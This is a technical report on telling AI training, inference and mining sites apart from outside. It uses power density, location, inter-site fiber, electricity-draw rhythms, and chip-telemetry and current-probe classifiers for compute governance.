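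Developers can change a site's announced power more easily than its buildings. STACK advertised its Loudoun County campus as 144 MW in one brochure (*144MW of Scale in Loudoun County*, 2025) and as 200 MW in another (*200MW of Scale in Loudoun County*, 2025). Both brochures describe two buildings on the same 122 acres. If the floor area stayed the same, the power density rose from 110 to 153 W per square foot before anyone had installed a server.

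Power ratings also overstate what the machines use. Vercellino and colleagues cite a test in which a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs never drew more than 8.4 kW, though it was rated at 10.2 kW.

Those Nvidia H100 servers, which were often air-cooled, are the main reason a low density doesn't rule out AI. Four of them make a 40 kW rack, but an operator with an older hall may install only one per rack, which gives roughly the same density as ordinary cloud equipment. A data center filled this way would have typical power per square foot even with accelerators in every row.

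Power per floor area works better as a check on other estimates. Epoch AI used it to reject an estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin. The limit for a plausible density will have to keep rising, however, as buildings get denser. Crusoe plans two more buildings at Abilene with 336 MW of IT load each. If they are the size of Building 3, they will have about 690 W per square foot, more than three times Building 3's density.

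## Do location and fiber links show whether a site trains or serves models?

Training and inference can run on the same racks in the same kind of building, so people who want to tell them apart often look at a site's location. Much of the data center industry puts inference near cities and training wherever power is cheap.

### The case for the rule

McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* makes the most detailed case that training and inference favor different locations. A large training run needs a lot of power, and no customer is waiting for its output. Inference runs alongside customers' applications and data, much of which is already in cloud data centers near big cities. McKinsey reports that about 70 percent of new core cloud campuses combine ordinary computing with inference, often in separate buildings or halls.

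Sites near big cities are also expensive and slow to bring online. In northern Virginia, new capacity can take 36 months or more, and land costs over $2 million an acre. McKinsey says operators get power 12 to 24 months sooner in markets such as Des Moines and San Antonio, where land costs up to 70 percent less. If training can go anywhere, it makes sense for operators to keep the expensive sites for inference.

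Bitcoin miners get similar advice when they consider moving into AI. Philpot wrote *Evaluating Bitcoin Mining Sites for AI Training & AI Inference* for Luxor Technology, a company that serves miners. He suggests that a mine within about 100 miles of a major metropolitan area may suit inference if it can get a fiber connection of around 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), with a backup. A rural mine with many megawatts of cheap power is a better candidate for training.

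Hitachi Energy (2026), which makes grid equipment, also classifies sites by size. It assigns campuses of about 200 MW or more to training, sites of 20 to 100 MW near large cities to regional inference, and sites under 10 MW, in places like telephone exchanges, to inference that needs the shortest delays.

All of this is advice about where to build. An outsider who uses it to guess what an existing site does assumes that operators follow it and that distance makes inference worse.

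### How much delay distance adds

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the speed of light in fiber as about 200 km per millisecond. A request has to reach the data center and the answer has to come back, so the minimum delay is about 1 millisecond for every 100 km between the user and the data center.

How much this matters depends on how long the model takes to respond. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* measured the time from sending a request to receiving the first piece of the answer, with reasoning switched off. For a prompt of about 50,000 tokens (units of text that average about four characters of English), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds. Epoch AI's fitted curves give about 1.1 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.5 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

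| Distance to the data center | Round trip in fiber | Compared with a 1.3-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles (161 km) | 1.6 ms | 0.1% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.8% |
| 4,000 km | 40 ms | 3% |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms | 8% |

Real delays are longer, because cables don't run in straight lines and opening a new encrypted connection takes one or two extra round trips. But even if the true figure were three times as high, a site 1,000 km away would add only about 30 ms. Distance also delays only the start of the answer, and after that the text arrives as fast as the model generates it.

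Epoch AI's prompts were long, and models answer short ones faster. *SkyWalker* (2025), which describes a system for spreading requests across regions, gives the example of a small model on a modest GPU that takes about 300 ms to process a 512-token prompt. Sending the request to another region typically adds up to 200 ms. Distance can therefore matter for a short question to a small model when the request travels between continents, but it rarely matters within one country.

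Waiting for a busy GPU can take longer than sending a request across an ocean. For *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent very short prompts to Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon's data centers around the world, collecting more than 900,000 timings in August 2025 and January 2026. The typical request got its fastest answer from the nearest region. But for users in London, northern Virginia and Oregon, the delay exceeded by only the slowest 5 percent of requests was lowest when they sent their requests to another continent. Martin and Dogar could not see inside Amazon's system, but they attribute the delays to queues for GPUs because the time needed to open a connection stayed steady while response times jumped.

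They also found that Amazon offered a larger model, Claude Opus 4.1, in only three regions, so most of its users were already far from the hardware. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges customers about 10 percent less if they let it send their requests to any of its commercial regions worldwide. Customers who have to keep data in one jurisdiction can limit the routing to an area such as Europe. Such limits are a reason to put inference in a particular country, but not necessarily near a city.

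### Chat, agents and faster uses

Agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, are even less sensitive to distance than chat. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model took about 40 minutes per task in a simulated test of computer use. If the agent made 2,400 round trips to a computer 1,000 km away in that time, the distance would add 24 seconds, or 1 percent.

Some uses of AI do have tight deadlines. MDC Data Centers, which operates data centers, argues that voice recognition, video processing and autonomous systems need sites in cities to get responses in under 10 ms. If the site were 1,000 km away, the round trip over fiber would take the full 10 ms and leave no time for computation. At 100 miles, 8.4 ms would remain.

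Voice conversations with a large model don't fit this description very well, because the model itself may need hundreds of milliseconds to respond. Live video fits better. At 30 frames per second, a system that has to process each frame before the next one arrives has 33 ms, and a 10 ms round trip takes nearly a third of that. Generating a video to be watched later has no such limit.

Applications that need a nearby data center tend to use small, fast models. These could run in the small city sites that Hitachi Energy describes, so accelerators in a 5 MW room at a telephone exchange are good evidence of inference. A location near a city is much weaker evidence of inference for a campus of hundreds of megawatts.

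### Sites that break the rule

The distance and size versions of the rule often give different results for the same site. The loads in the table below are Epoch AI's estimates, from its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Colossus 1* and the Atlanta figure given earlier.

| Site | IT load | Nearest large city | Use suggested by distance | Use suggested by size | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
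| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Fort Worth, about 150 miles | Training | Training | Training and inference |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 636 MW | Atlanta, about 25 miles | Inference | Training | Designed for training, also for inference |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 MW | Memphis, in the city | Inference | Training | Built for training, now used for inference |

OpenAI has run both training and inference at Abilene, although the site is remote and enormous and looks like the rule's best example. It evidently did not think Abilene was too far from its users. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. It had also reported running inference there in the summer of 2025, soon after the first racks arrived, according to CCStartup's *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* (2025). That September, a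 speaker at an event on the site said that all the planned building would still fall short of the demand from ChatGPT alone, as Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported.

Colossus 1 has been an exception to both the location and size versions of the rule. xAI built it in Memphis and trained its Grok models there, although its location would suggest inference. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the site to answer requests from Claude subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). The site's size therefore now wrongly suggests training.

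Microsoft's other Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, is about 30 miles from Milwaukee and 70 miles from Chicago, so both of the company's best-known training campuses are well inside the 100-mile zone.

The zone is also too big to be very informative. A circle with a 100-mile radius covers about 31,400 square miles, nearly the area of South Carolina, and the United States has more than 50 metropolitan areas of over a million people. A large share of the country's data centers would be within 100 miles of one even if their owners ignored network delay.

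Companies also choose locations for reasons unrelated to the workload, which makes location a less reliable clue. Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* describes companies moving away from cities to avoid local opposition and rising utility costs. They might do so for inference sites as readily as for training sites.

If a company adds accelerators to an established cloud campus, next to its customers' databases and applications, inference is the better guess. McKinsey's figure for mixed campuses supports this narrower version of the rule, which depends on knowing what else is on the campus rather than how far it is from a city.

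### Which links matter

Three kinds of network connect the chips in AI data centers, and they differ enormously in capacity.

The fastest links are inside the building. At Microsoft's Atlanta site, GPUs in different racks can exchange data at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Epoch AI calculates that an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs has 28,800 Gb/s of connections to the rest of the data center, nearly 300 times the capacity of the link Philpot recommends for a whole inference site. A network this fast across thousands of racks would be good evidence that the owner wants to be able to train large models, but nobody outside the building can see it.

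Serving text takes very little network capacity. A site answering a million people at once, at 50 tokens per second each and four bytes per token, would send 1.6 Gb/s of text. Sending each token as a separate encrypted message adds a lot of overhead, but even fifty times as much traffic would be 80 Gb/s, which fits in Philpot's 100 Gb/s link. Video needs far more capacity, and 20,000 viewers at 5 Mb/s each would fill the same link.

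An ordinary fiber connection to the internet fits every use. Training sites need one to bring in data and send out finished models, and cloud sites need one to serve their customers.

Among a site's fiber links, those to other campuses could distinguish training, because one training run can span several sites if they exchange results fast enough.

### How one training run spans several sites

The usual way to train one model across several sites is data parallelism, in which the sites alternate between computing and exchanging results, as chips do within a single site. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training data, and the sites combine their results before starting the next batch.

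Epoch AI worked out what this would require for a hypothetical 10 GW run on 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber. The time for each exchange is roughly

distance × 5 microseconds per km + (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ link capacity.

The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters, or about 1.15 petabits at 16 bits each (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Sending that much data over links of 6 petabits per second (Pb/s) takes about 190 ms, and light takes another 24 ms to travel 4,800 km, for a total close to Epoch AI's 220 ms. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, so even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take less than 5 percent longer.

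Most of that total comes from the capacity of the links, and little comes from distance. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. It still expects developers to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power for it, because a network of sites is harder to operate and gives the training run more ways to fail.

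Several companies have published details of such networks.

| Network | Reach | Reported size or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater | Wisconsin to Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) | Up to 400 Tb/s on the company's AI network |
| Meta Prometheus | Several buildings in one region | 16–48 Pb/s between each pair of regions |
| Google Virgo | Several data center sites | Over 1 million TPUs in one training cluster |
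| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | Four US regions | 2–5 Gb/s |

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company accepting distance in order to get power. It says it put its second site far from the first because of the land and power available, and that the sites are meant to work together on one training job. If one link had all 400 Tb/s of capacity to itself, the sites could exchange results for a model of 2 trillion parameters in about 80 ms, plus under 6 ms of travel time. The capacity figure comes from a Microsoft executive's speech, given before the Atlanta site opened and quoted by Lockwood in *Multicluster training*. The distance comes from Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

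Meta has looked for sites closer together. According to a Meta engineering post copied on EngGist, the company searched outward from its existing campuses because delay between machines was hurting performance. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the layer of switches that connects the buildings. Even there, the machines in a building can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as their links to that layer can carry, so software has to keep most of the traffic inside the building.

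Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google's network can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several. These figures describe the network's capacity, not the number of chips used in a particular training run. But Google did train an early version of its Gemini model across multiple sites, according to Lockwood. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

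Some training work doesn't need such links. Epoch AI expects future projects to use much of their computing to generate synthetic data and have models practice tasks, and both are easy to divide among distant sites.

### Training without special fiber

The last network in the table shows that fiber links can fail to reveal training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over 2–5 Gb/s, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide. Each site trains on its own for a while, then sends a summary of its changes, and the other sites keep working while they wait for it. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, against 198 Gb/s for ordinary data parallelism, and the resulting models scored 64.1 and 64.4 percent, respectively, on standard tests.

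The model was small, and a larger one has more parameters to exchange. If the required bandwidth grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 170–420 Gb/s. A few ordinary data center connections could carry that much, which is far less than the petabits per second of capacity that Meta has built.

Training across multiple sites may still not replace large, tightly connected clusters. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, sees it as a way to use spare capacity, while the most demanding parts of training stay in purpose-built facilities. Loose groups of volunteers or small companies can also train models over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* judges this technically feasible at the scale of the leading models, but considers such groups unlikely to gather enough chips this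 decade.

### What visible fiber construction can support

Companies usually bury long-distance fiber along major highways, so outsiders can find a new route through its permits and construction work. The route's endpoints are the most useful evidence. A cable from a campus to the nearest internet exchange could serve any kind of data center, but a new, direct route between two large AI campuses suggests that their owner wants them to work together, which benefits training more than any other workload.

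Fiber links between data centers only suggest that a site trains models, because cloud companies also use them to copy customers' data and to move work from busy sites to quieter ones. Microsoft says its network lets it distribute many kinds of AI work, including inference, among its sites.

A trench doesn't show how much data the cable inside it can carry. Epoch AI's 6 Pb/s link would need about 120 pairs of fibers, and Meta's 16–48 Pb/s would need roughly 310 to 940 pairs at the same capacity per pair. Manufacturers sell single cables with several thousand fibers, so a link for ordinary cloud traffic and a link for a giant training run could look identical from the road. Public estimates of capacity depend on what the owner announces.

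A lack of fiber construction is even weaker evidence. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points to the large amount of unused fiber already in the ground across the United States, known as dark fiber, which companies could use to connect training sites. Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for its AI network, some of it new and some acquired years earlier and repurposed. A company with a gigawatt on one campus can also train there without a link to another campus.

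An inspector with access to the site could learn more by counting the fibers that leave it and checking the equipment at each end. Serving text would not explain a capacity of petabits per second. A low capacity would rule out training a very large model across sites with ordinary data parallelism, but not with Google's slower method, and it would not rule out training inside the building. Limiting traffic would not reliably prevent multi-site training, because Google needed only 2–5 Gb/s for its 12-billion-parameter model, less than a busy chat service might use.

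## What does each kind of computing look like in the power supply?

A site's electricity use changes with the work its chips are doing, while its location and fiber links stay the same. Chips draw more power when they calculate than when they wait, and the mix of calculating and waiting differs between training, inference and mining. An observer with a meter can look for these patterns over seconds, hours or days.

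### Inside a training step

In a training step, each GPU first runs its share of the data through the model to produce predictions, then works backward to calculate how the parameters should change. During this phase it draws close to its rated power, which is 700 watts for an Nvidia H100. The GPUs then exchange results until each holds the same combined result, an operation called all-reduce.

Moving data takes much less power than arithmetic. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in large production runs, a GPU's power can fall close to its idle level while the GPUs exchange data. The drop begins when the arithmetic units run out of work. Thousands of GPUs start each training step together and wait for one another at the end, so their power drops at nearly the same moment and the site's demand falls too.

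The length of the cycle depends on the model, the chips and the size of the job. Choukse and colleagues report swings that repeat from about once a second to once every tens of seconds. In one run on H100 servers, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned this behavior into a model for grid studies. Each cycle has a length of

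T = 1 ÷ (f₀ × (1 + ξ)),

where f₀ is the usual frequency of the run and ξ is a new random number for each cycle, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Cycle lengths therefore vary by about 10 percent. Each cycle has a high phase at roughly full power and a low phase at reduced power, with small random variations in both. Ko and Zhu use different values for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task.

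| | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Share of each cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in the low phase | 30% | 80% |

The fine-tuning values describe only the early part of the job. Later on, according to Ko and Zhu, power stays high with little fluctuation.

If a training run repeatedly draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and then 70 MW for 0.3 seconds, a meter that takes ten readings a second would record every drop, but one that reports 15-minute averages would record a flat 91 MW.

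Ko and Zhu took their values from published measurements and grid reports, because no public data existed for the largest AI sites. They left out inference, which they expected to run at small, separate facilities. That assumption is no longer safe, because Colossus 1 now uses 340 MW of IT load for inference.

### How large the swings are

The 30 percent drop in Ko and Zhu's model is an average. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes a much deeper drop, with each H100 falling from 700 W to its idle power of about 100 W. Including power supply losses, the swing is 667 W per GPU, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 GPUs in step. With Ko and Zhu's drop, the same cluster would swing by about 23 MW. Part of the difference depends on software, because some programs overlap the exchange with computing, which shortens the pause.

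Grid engineers also want to know how much of a swing is concentrated at one frequency, because a steady push at the wrong frequency can make turbines and long transmission lines oscillate. If power alternates between two levels that differ by ΔP, and stays at the higher one for a share d of the time, the strongest single frequency has an amplitude of

(2 × ΔP ÷ π) × sin(π × d).

With ΔP at 66.7 MW and d at 0.8, the amplitude is 24.9 MW. Southern Company, a US utility, allows a site at most 10 MW in any narrow band of frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). A site with a run like this would need to smooth its power draw to connect there.

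*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes power swings at a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. When one training job occupies most of the GPUs, their individual fluctuations add up to large swings for the whole site. Racks reach their peaks within milliseconds of one another, which makes the swings less abrupt but does not hide a one-second cycle. Meta settled on a limit of 1,020 W per GPU. If all 83,000 dropped 30 percent from that limit together, demand would fall by about 25 MW, a sixth of the site's supply. In Meta's tests, software that gives the GPUs dummy work during pauses in training removed the swings.

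Oracle, which rents out AI clusters, says in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* that power swings at its scale can reach "tens or even hundreds of megawatts." Tens of megawatts is consistent with the estimates above. A 200 MW swing would require about 300,000 H100s to change power at the same time, even if each fell all the way to idle.

Some fluctuations are faster than the main cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the high-power phase can contain its own ripple of 5 to 30 Hz. GPUs can also exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds when a burst of work begins. In Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), Drew Baglino, whose company is developing equipment to manage such fluctuations, says that a 1 GW facility may use 1.5 GW "for a split second." The grid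 probably doesn't have to supply that peak, since Choukse and colleagues say that designers usually keep these short peaks from passing beyond the rack's power supply.

### Checkpoints, failures and restarts

Training runs also have larger, less frequent drops in power. When a run saves a checkpoint, the GPUs wait while the system writes the model to storage. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that power falls steeply and rises sharply again tens of seconds later. Mughees and colleagues put the low point at 20 to 25 percent of full power. A hardware failure that stops the job causes a similar drop, which lasts until the run restarts.

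Meta reported these effects in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which says that checkpoints, exchanges between GPUs, and the start or end of a job could change a data center's power by "tens of megawatts" at once. Mughees and colleagues report that the largest model was trained on 16,000 H100s. In eight-GPU servers rated at 10.2 kW per server, those GPUs would draw about 20 MW in total. A swing of tens of megawatts would therefore require nearly the whole cluster to stop, and ordinary training steps probably caused smaller swings.

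A checkpoint is harder to notice when the meter averages power over a longer period. If power drops to a quarter of its normal level for 30 seconds, a 15-minute average falls by only 2.5 percent, while a one-minute average that contains the whole pause falls by about 38 percent. Utilities usually compare planned and actual use over 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues, so a grid operator's routine records would show a checkpoint faintly if at all.

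Other parts of a training job can look different from its steady phase. Vercellino and colleagues, at a US national laboratory, ran standard benchmark jobs several times each on up to 16 servers with four H100s apiece, recording GPU and processor power every 0.1 seconds. Fine-tuning a language model began with about three minutes of rising power while the software loaded the model and data. Training an image generator on 16 servers produced swings between about 12 and 48 kW, mostly when training paused so the model could generate test images. The largest job used only 64 GPUs, so these results show the power profile of a single small job, not of a large site. The recordings are public as *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), with readings five or ten times a second.

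### How inference uses power

A language model answers a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, and this heavy arithmetic makes the GPU draw 80 to 90 percent of its rated power. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and power falls to 40 to 60 percent because the chip spends much of this phase waiting for data from its memory. These figures come from Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), *From Servers to Sites*.

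A server handles many requests together. With continuous batching, new requests join the group and finished ones leave at every step, so the server may process one request's prompt while generating tokens for dozens of others. Wilkins and colleagues found that a server's power closely follows the number of active requests and jumps when a new prompt arrives.

The researchers measured power four times a second on servers with eight A100 or H100 GPUs. They tested seven models at request rates from one every eight seconds to four per second, and used the recordings to build a simulator that turns a list of incoming requests into a power profile. On recordings not used to train the simulator, its estimate of total energy was typically within 5 percent for conventional models. The error was about 11 percent for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

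A server's power draw stops rising once it is busy enough. In the national laboratory's tests, a server rated at 3.5 kW levelled off near 2.8 kW at about 25 prompts per second. A meter therefore can't distinguish a busy inference server from an overloaded one whose users are waiting.

Kimpson and colleagues modeled the irregular fluctuations of a single inference system as noise spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with extra pulses when prompts arrive. They deliberately made the noise strong, and inference fluctuated more than training in the frequency range where they search for a training rhythm. The size of the fluctuations alone is therefore a poor clue, but only the training run had a clear peak at one frequency.

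### Why separate servers smooth one another out

At a large inference site, many servers work on unrelated requests. While one is processing a prompt, another may be idle, so some of their fluctuations cancel. The standard deviation of the total power of N servers is √N times that of one server if they vary independently, and N times if they rise and fall together.

Suppose a site has 10,000 servers. Each averages 6 kW, with a standard deviation of 2 kW.

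| How the servers fluctuate | Average total | Standard deviation of total | Share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60 MW | 0.2 MW | 0.3% |
| With a correlation of 0.01 | 60 MW | 2 MW | 3% |
| In step | 60 MW | 20 MW | 33% |

In the middle row, servers share a small part of their fluctuation, perhaps because they receive more requests at the same time. Even this weak correlation makes the total ten times as variable as it would be if the servers were independent. The variance of the total is σ² × (N + N × (N − 1) × ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of one server's power draw and ρ is the correlation between any two servers. The second term dominates when N is large.

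The laboratory measurements support the bottom row for training. When Vercellino and colleagues added servers to a job, the standard deviation of the job's power grew in proportion to the number of servers. They tested at most 16 servers, but Meta's experience suggests that much of the effect persists with tens of thousands of GPUs.

Wilkins and colleagues used their simulator to model 240 A100 servers running inference on a day of real coding requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with the timing shifted at random for each server. The standard deviation was 58 percent of average power for one server and 12.7 percent for the whole site. The site figure would have been about 3.8 percent if the servers had been fully independent. The remaining variation is probably mostly the daily cycle, because the servers all get busier over the same hours and only their second-to-second differences largely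 cancel.

If a model is too big for one server, several servers work in step on each answer, and the formula should use the number of these groups as the number of independent units. A site with 100 groups would have fluctuations ten times as large, relative to its average, as a site with 10,000.

### Mining, cloud and scientific computing

A bitcoin mine should have the steadiest demand of these sites. Each machine repeats the same calculation without waiting for users or other machines, so it should draw nearly constant power while switched on. Small variations largely cancel across a site. If each of the 17,280 machines at Hut 8's Vega mine fluctuated independently by 5 percent, the total would fluctuate by about 0.04 percent. These expectations come from how the machines work, not from measurements of a mine. Heat, faults and maintenance would change the total slowly, and miners switch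 machines off when power is expensive.

A mine can therefore look just like a large training run over hours, but its power draw should be much flatter over seconds because mining machines have no step at which they all pause.

Power use in ordinary cloud computing is smooth from second to second because many unrelated programs share the site. Ko and Zhu describe the demand from tasks such as web hosting and payment processing as relatively small and stable. Huang and colleagues write that operators of traditional data centers rarely see power change by megawatts within a second. Over a day, though, power use can rise and fall with customers' activity. A processor in the national laboratory's servers drew about 64 W when idle and 339 W under a stress test, so a site's power use could follow a daily cycle if many processors become busy at the same hours.

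Scientific computing doesn't have one typical profile. Researchers submit jobs to a queue, and the site's power draw changes as jobs start and end. A climate simulation can produce a rhythm like AI training's, since its processors also wait for one another. A collection of small jobs would look more like cloud computing. Kestrel, the machine that Vercellino and colleagues used, has 2,314 servers without GPUs and only 156 with them, so its profile would depend on which jobs were running and on which part of the machine.

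### Is training steady while inference follows the day?

Grid planners often assume that training draws steady power all day while inference rises and falls with its users. Mughees and colleagues describe training as similar to a steady industrial load when viewed hour by hour, and inference as having pronounced daily and weekly patterns. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) puts inference at 90 to 100 percent of capacity during business hours and 45 to 50 percent between 1 and 5 a.m.

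*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) shows much flatter power use. It measures steadiness by load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. Its inference site has a load factor of 92.3 percent over a day, not far below the 98.7 percent of its training site. Both profiles are artificial data that a Berkeley Lab tool generated from the user's settings, so they are not measurements either.

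Public hourly records from real sites are rare. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published one set of figures, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight GPUs each, which was 82 percent of its peak of 278. These are server counts, not power readings, but they describe real traffic.

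The table compares these figures with simulations by Wilkins and colleagues and by Vercellino and colleagues. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 1 MW inference site and a 10 MW site that ran many training and fine-tuning jobs. Utilization here means the average share of servers in use.

| Site and period | Basis | Average as share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one day (*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity*) | Artificial data | 98.7% |
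| Inference, one day (same source) | Artificial data | 92.3% |
| Inference, one day (Wilkins and colleagues) | Simulation with real requests | 84% |
| Inference, one day (Atlas Cloud) | Count of DeepSeek's servers in use | 82% |
| Inference, one year, at 40, 60 and 80% utilization (Vercellino and colleagues) | Simulation | 49, 66 and 83% |
| Training and fine-tuning jobs, one year, at 40, 60 and 80% utilization (same source) | Simulation | 49, 65 and 81% |

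The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the common assumption. At the same utilization, the inference site and the site running training jobs have nearly the same load factor. Over a year, utilization affected the steadiness of a site's power draw far more than whether it ran training or inference. These results depend on the simulation's inputs, though, which included request patterns from Azure and job records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

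Training jobs can have a daily cycle because people start them. In the simulated training site, job submissions increased after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m., and the cycle was clearest when the site was 40 to 60 percent full. In the Shanghai laboratory's two real development clusters, about 30 percent of the GPUs were idle, and each idle GPU drew 60 W, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024).

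The assumption holds better for one giant run that fills a site for weeks, though daily conditions still have a small effect. During the largest Llama 3 run, Meta saw training speed vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day because midday heat affected the speed and voltage of the GPUs.

Power use for inference can vary less over the day than users' habits suggest, partly because a service may have users in many time zones. If two equally large groups live eight hours apart and each has a smooth daily cycle, their combined demand swings half as much, relative to its average, as either group's does alone. If they live 12 hours apart, the swing disappears. Companies can also route requests between regions, as Amazon does, so a site in Virginia may be serving users in Asia while local customers sleep. The Azure data that Wilkins and colleagues used recorded coding requests, which probably follow office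 hours more closely than requests to a worldwide chat service do.

Batch work, which nobody is waiting for, can fill quiet hours, because an operator can run it whenever GPUs are free.

An inference fleet with more demand than it can serve will also draw nearly constant power. At 80 percent average utilization, the simulated inference site's daily cycle had largely faded because its servers were full much of the time, but the site failed to complete about 15 percent of requests within the time allowed. Operators who want fast answers will usually keep more spare capacity, which brings back the daily cycle unless they give that capacity other work at night.

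At night, DeepSeek moved servers from inference to research and training, so its site's power use may have varied much less than the number of servers running inference. An hourly meter on such a site could show steady demand even though the work had changed. A meter that takes several readings a second might pick up the rhythm of training at night if the training jobs were large enough to stand out from the rest of the load.

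## Can a power meter outside the computers detect training?

A large training run should create a regular pattern in a site's power use, because its chips pause together about once a second to exchange results. An inspector has to pick out that pattern from the site's other power use, after the power has passed through transformers, batteries and power supplies. Researchers have tried to detect training from measurements inside the chip, on the cable that feeds it, and at a meter for the whole site. The tests on real AI hardware used one to eight GPUs, and the whole-site tests used simulated power data.

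### Readings from inside the chip

Nvidia GPUs report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to data center chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 65 of scientific computing and 36 of cryptocurrency mining. The mining runs used GPUs, so they don't represent bitcoin mines, which use machines that can't train models.

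They trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on these recordings and tested it on runs they had held back. It correctly labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows as training or other work. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and mistook 3.06 percent of the other work for training. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows. On types of GPU that were not in its training data, the classifier was more than 99 percent accurate for ordinary runs.

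Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect a difference. For each token of text, training runs the model forwards and then backwards, and the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as a forward pass alone. An outsider can't check this ratio directly, because a power meter doesn't count tokens.

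These results assume honest readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a real monitoring system would need tamper-proof counters, a signed connection to the inspector, and protection for the monitoring program itself. A meter that the inspector owns needs none of these, but it measures only one of the nine signals.

### A probe on the GPU's power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so it doesn't rely on the GPU's software. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three forms of training. They also covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle GPU.

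Their classifier first decides whether the GPU is doing AI work and then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models they hadn't used to build it. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's parameters at the end of a step. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which makes the chip's current quieter than during the arithmetic before it.

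This signal differs from the training rhythm at a large site, because the probe barely responds to changes slower than 34 cycles a second and a single GPU has no other chips to wait for. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of readings 256-fold, but that still left about 39,000 readings a second. Their 97 percent accuracy therefore doesn't apply to a meter on a site's supply, which would take perhaps ten readings a second. The method also needs a probe on every GPU being monitored, or about 50,000 probes for one of Crusoe's buildings at Abilene.

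Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe on the same type of GPU, but started from the operator's declaration of what the GPU would run. The monitor flags activity that doesn't resemble the declared workload. Kimpson fitted it only to recordings of an idle GPU, a GPU reading prompts and a GPU generating text, so it needed no examples of training. It scores how unusual each five-second window is and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

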